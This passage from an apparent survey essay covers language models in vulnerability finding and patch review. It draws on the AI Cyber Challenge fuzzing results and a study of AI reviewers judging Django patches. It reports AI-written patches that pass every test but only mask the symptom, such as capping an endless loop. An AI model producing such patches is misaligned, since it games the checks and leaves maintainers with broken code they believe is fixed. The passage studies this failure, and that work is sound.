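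Checking whether an input triggers a flaw takes little computation, but finding that input can be extremely hard. If a flaw appears only when the input contains eight particular bytes, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities, and trying them all at 10,000 a second would take about 58 million years. Fuzzers do much better when they get feedback. If the program checks one byte at a time and runs new code after each correct one, the fuzzer can keep the bytes it has already found and needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. It loses this feedback if the program first decompresses or decodes the input, because a nearly correct guess then produces the same behavior as any other wrong one. A language model can read the code, work out what input the program requires, and write it.

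The largest test of this idea is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the results and separately ran conventional fuzzing on the 63 flaws the organisers had planted.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the competing systems | Found by neither |
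|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone did not. For 15 of them, the system had a record of which lines of code had recently changed, so a model could analyze the change and write an input to test it. Triggering others required correctly structured documents or text that passed through several encodings. The Java programs mostly needed such inputs, which is one reason fuzzing did so badly on them.

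The systems contain much more than a language model, so these counts don't isolate the model's contribution. Zhang and colleagues still attribute most of the extra finds to the models, partly because three teams found several of these flaws using little besides basic fuzzing and models. Two teams also used a conventional method for steering a fuzzer towards particular code, but it didn't lead them to any flaw in recently changed code that teams without it had missed.

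Ablations from 2026 show a similar pattern. *ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer for servers that provide tools to AI agents. Without its two language-model stages, the fuzzer still reported about two-thirds as many bugs on 273 servers, though nobody checked these reports by hand. *EchoFuzz* (2026), which tests the programs that run on blockchains, found 50.4% more flaws with a model than with conventional code analysis alone, so the code alone found about two-thirds as many. In the AI Cyber Challenge, fuzzing alone found 34 (61%) of the 56 flaws that anybody found. The systems and baselines are too different for this agreement to mean much, but in each case the models added a lot to code that already found most of the flaws.

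The flaws that need a model to find them may also be the harder ones. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that without its model-guided fuzzing, the system found 19 of 40 test flaws and none of the flaws rated hard. The competition systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's models would probably find more of the flaws that fuzzing misses.

### When the checker is wrong

A crash is good evidence of a flaw, but a run without one is only weak evidence that the code is sound. Two flaws caused problems that better models would not have fixed. The first, which was planted, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some teams' systems ran it once and discarded a correct answer. The second was visible only with a particular error detector switched on, and just one team handled it properly.

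Checkers can also raise false alarms. By default, *ToFu* uses a model to choose which error detectors to run on each server. Switching on all 74 detectors instead more than doubled the number of reports, but over 90% of the reports for tools flagged only in that setting were false. Here the model added value by choosing suitable checks, though it sometimes chose badly. One flaw went unreported because the model had picked a detector that doesn't work with the server's programming language.

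The agent Moutesidis studied had no such checker for the flaws it reported, which may be why a reviewing model was so useful there.

Much of the difference between the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge came from ordinary engineering. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some teams' systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran standard fuzzing and two existing patching agents could have finished in the top three. A team whose system keeps running out of disk space would gain more from fixing that than from using a better model.

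### Patches that pass every test

Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report that their system, which came fourth in the competition, found 28 flaws and patched 14.

Code can check part of a patch by rebuilding the program, confirming that the old input no longer causes a crash, and running the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches, then asked experts to review those that passed all these checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the symptom without correcting its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along the edges of the picture.

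A second model could review such patches before anyone accepts them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the standard tests, but Shen and colleagues classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests, and the other 35 as correct.

Each reviewer received the problem description, the code and the patch. It could run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't read the stricter tests. Shen and colleagues varied the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. They registered their hypotheses for Claude Opus 5.5 in advance, but the comparisons for the two smaller models were exploratory.

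| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had rejected at low effort. Raising effort from medium to high made almost no difference for Opus but helped the smaller models.

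A reviewer with these error rates can still be worth using. About one in six of the Django patches that passed the standard tests failed the stricter ones. At that rate, 167 of every 1,000 such patches would be wrong. Opus at medium effort would stop about 88 of these and reject about 48 correct patches, reducing the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 16.7% to 9.1%. At less than ten cents per review, many teams would accept that trade, as long as they didn't treat approval as proof that a patch is correct.

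The true miss rate may be lower, because the problem descriptions for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required what the stricter test checked. Another model made that assessment after the reviews, so it is uncertain. At medium effort, Opus accepted one of the six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement. Shen and colleagues also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews. With the original labels, Opus at medium effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 4 of 30 correct ones. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review system of this kind, although the results do not favor such systems.

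Across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch had named the defect. The reviewer may have treated the missing behaviour as something nobody had asked for. This is another example of a specification gap, because neither a test nor a reviewer can reliably enforce an unwritten requirement.

Reviewers supported 216 of 232 patch rejections with evidence that code could check, either a specific input and its result or a command they had run and its output. A program could rerun the input or command before the rejection took effect. Review would then be more like vulnerability finding, where the model searches and code checks. The office could have its judge give similar evidence. If the judge flags an invoice as possibly already paid, it should name the earlier payment so that code can compare the two. This would catch mistaken objections but not mistaken approvals,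 since an approval includes nothing specific to check.

The study doesn't show whether better tests could replace the reviewer. The stricter tests would have caught nearly all of the wrong patches, but only because they had helped define which patches were wrong. The test writers also had the official fix to work from, which a team reviewing a new patch wouldn't have. They used a language model for part of the work, so even these tests relied on a learned component.

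### Cases that break the pattern

In these studies, learned components generally did better where code could easily reject their mistakes. But the tasks also differ in how common the bad cases are. On Django, Opus at medium effort would catch nearly two wrong patches for each correct one it rejected. With the same error rates and one attack in 1,000 events, it would raise roughly 108 false alarms for each attack it caught. Differences in base rates could therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of checkable tasks.

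Some learned intrusion detectors also work well without a checker. On Theia, Guerra and colleagues found that lowering the alarm threshold of their own neural detector raised its F1 score from 0.251 to 0.623. At that threshold, the detector scored more than twice as high as the allowlist and raised far fewer false alarms. They chose the threshold by trying several on the test data, whereas a company would have to choose one without knowing which alarms were correct. Still, the detector clearly captured useful information that the allowlist didn't. Theia's records were 87% complete, compared with 24% to 53% for the other datasets, which may be why a more complex model was worth using there. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports a similar result for software that identifies types of network traffic, where a simple baseline matched or beat complex models on several laboratory datasets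 but did worse than them on data from a real network.

Language models may also be better at reviewing alerts than Canale's results suggest. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the alerts in one dataset, including all the false alerts. In a second dataset, it classified 97.1% correctly but missed one of only five real attacks. With so few attacks, its true catch rate could be anywhere from under 40% to over 95%.

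Detectors can rank differently on unfamiliar networks than on disguised attacks. On an unfamiliar network, Atif and Ali's small language model raised false alarms on 78% of harmless traffic, and a conventional learned classifier did much better. When they altered attacks to avoid detection, the language model's F1 score was about 17 points higher.

In vulnerability finding, learned components sometimes add little even when their output is easy to check. Checking was as easy for the C programs in the AI Cyber Challenge as for the Java ones, but fuzzing alone found three-quarters of the flaws in C and only about a sixth of those in Java. A good checker makes it safe to use an unreliable searcher, but how much the searcher adds depends on what ordinary code can already find.
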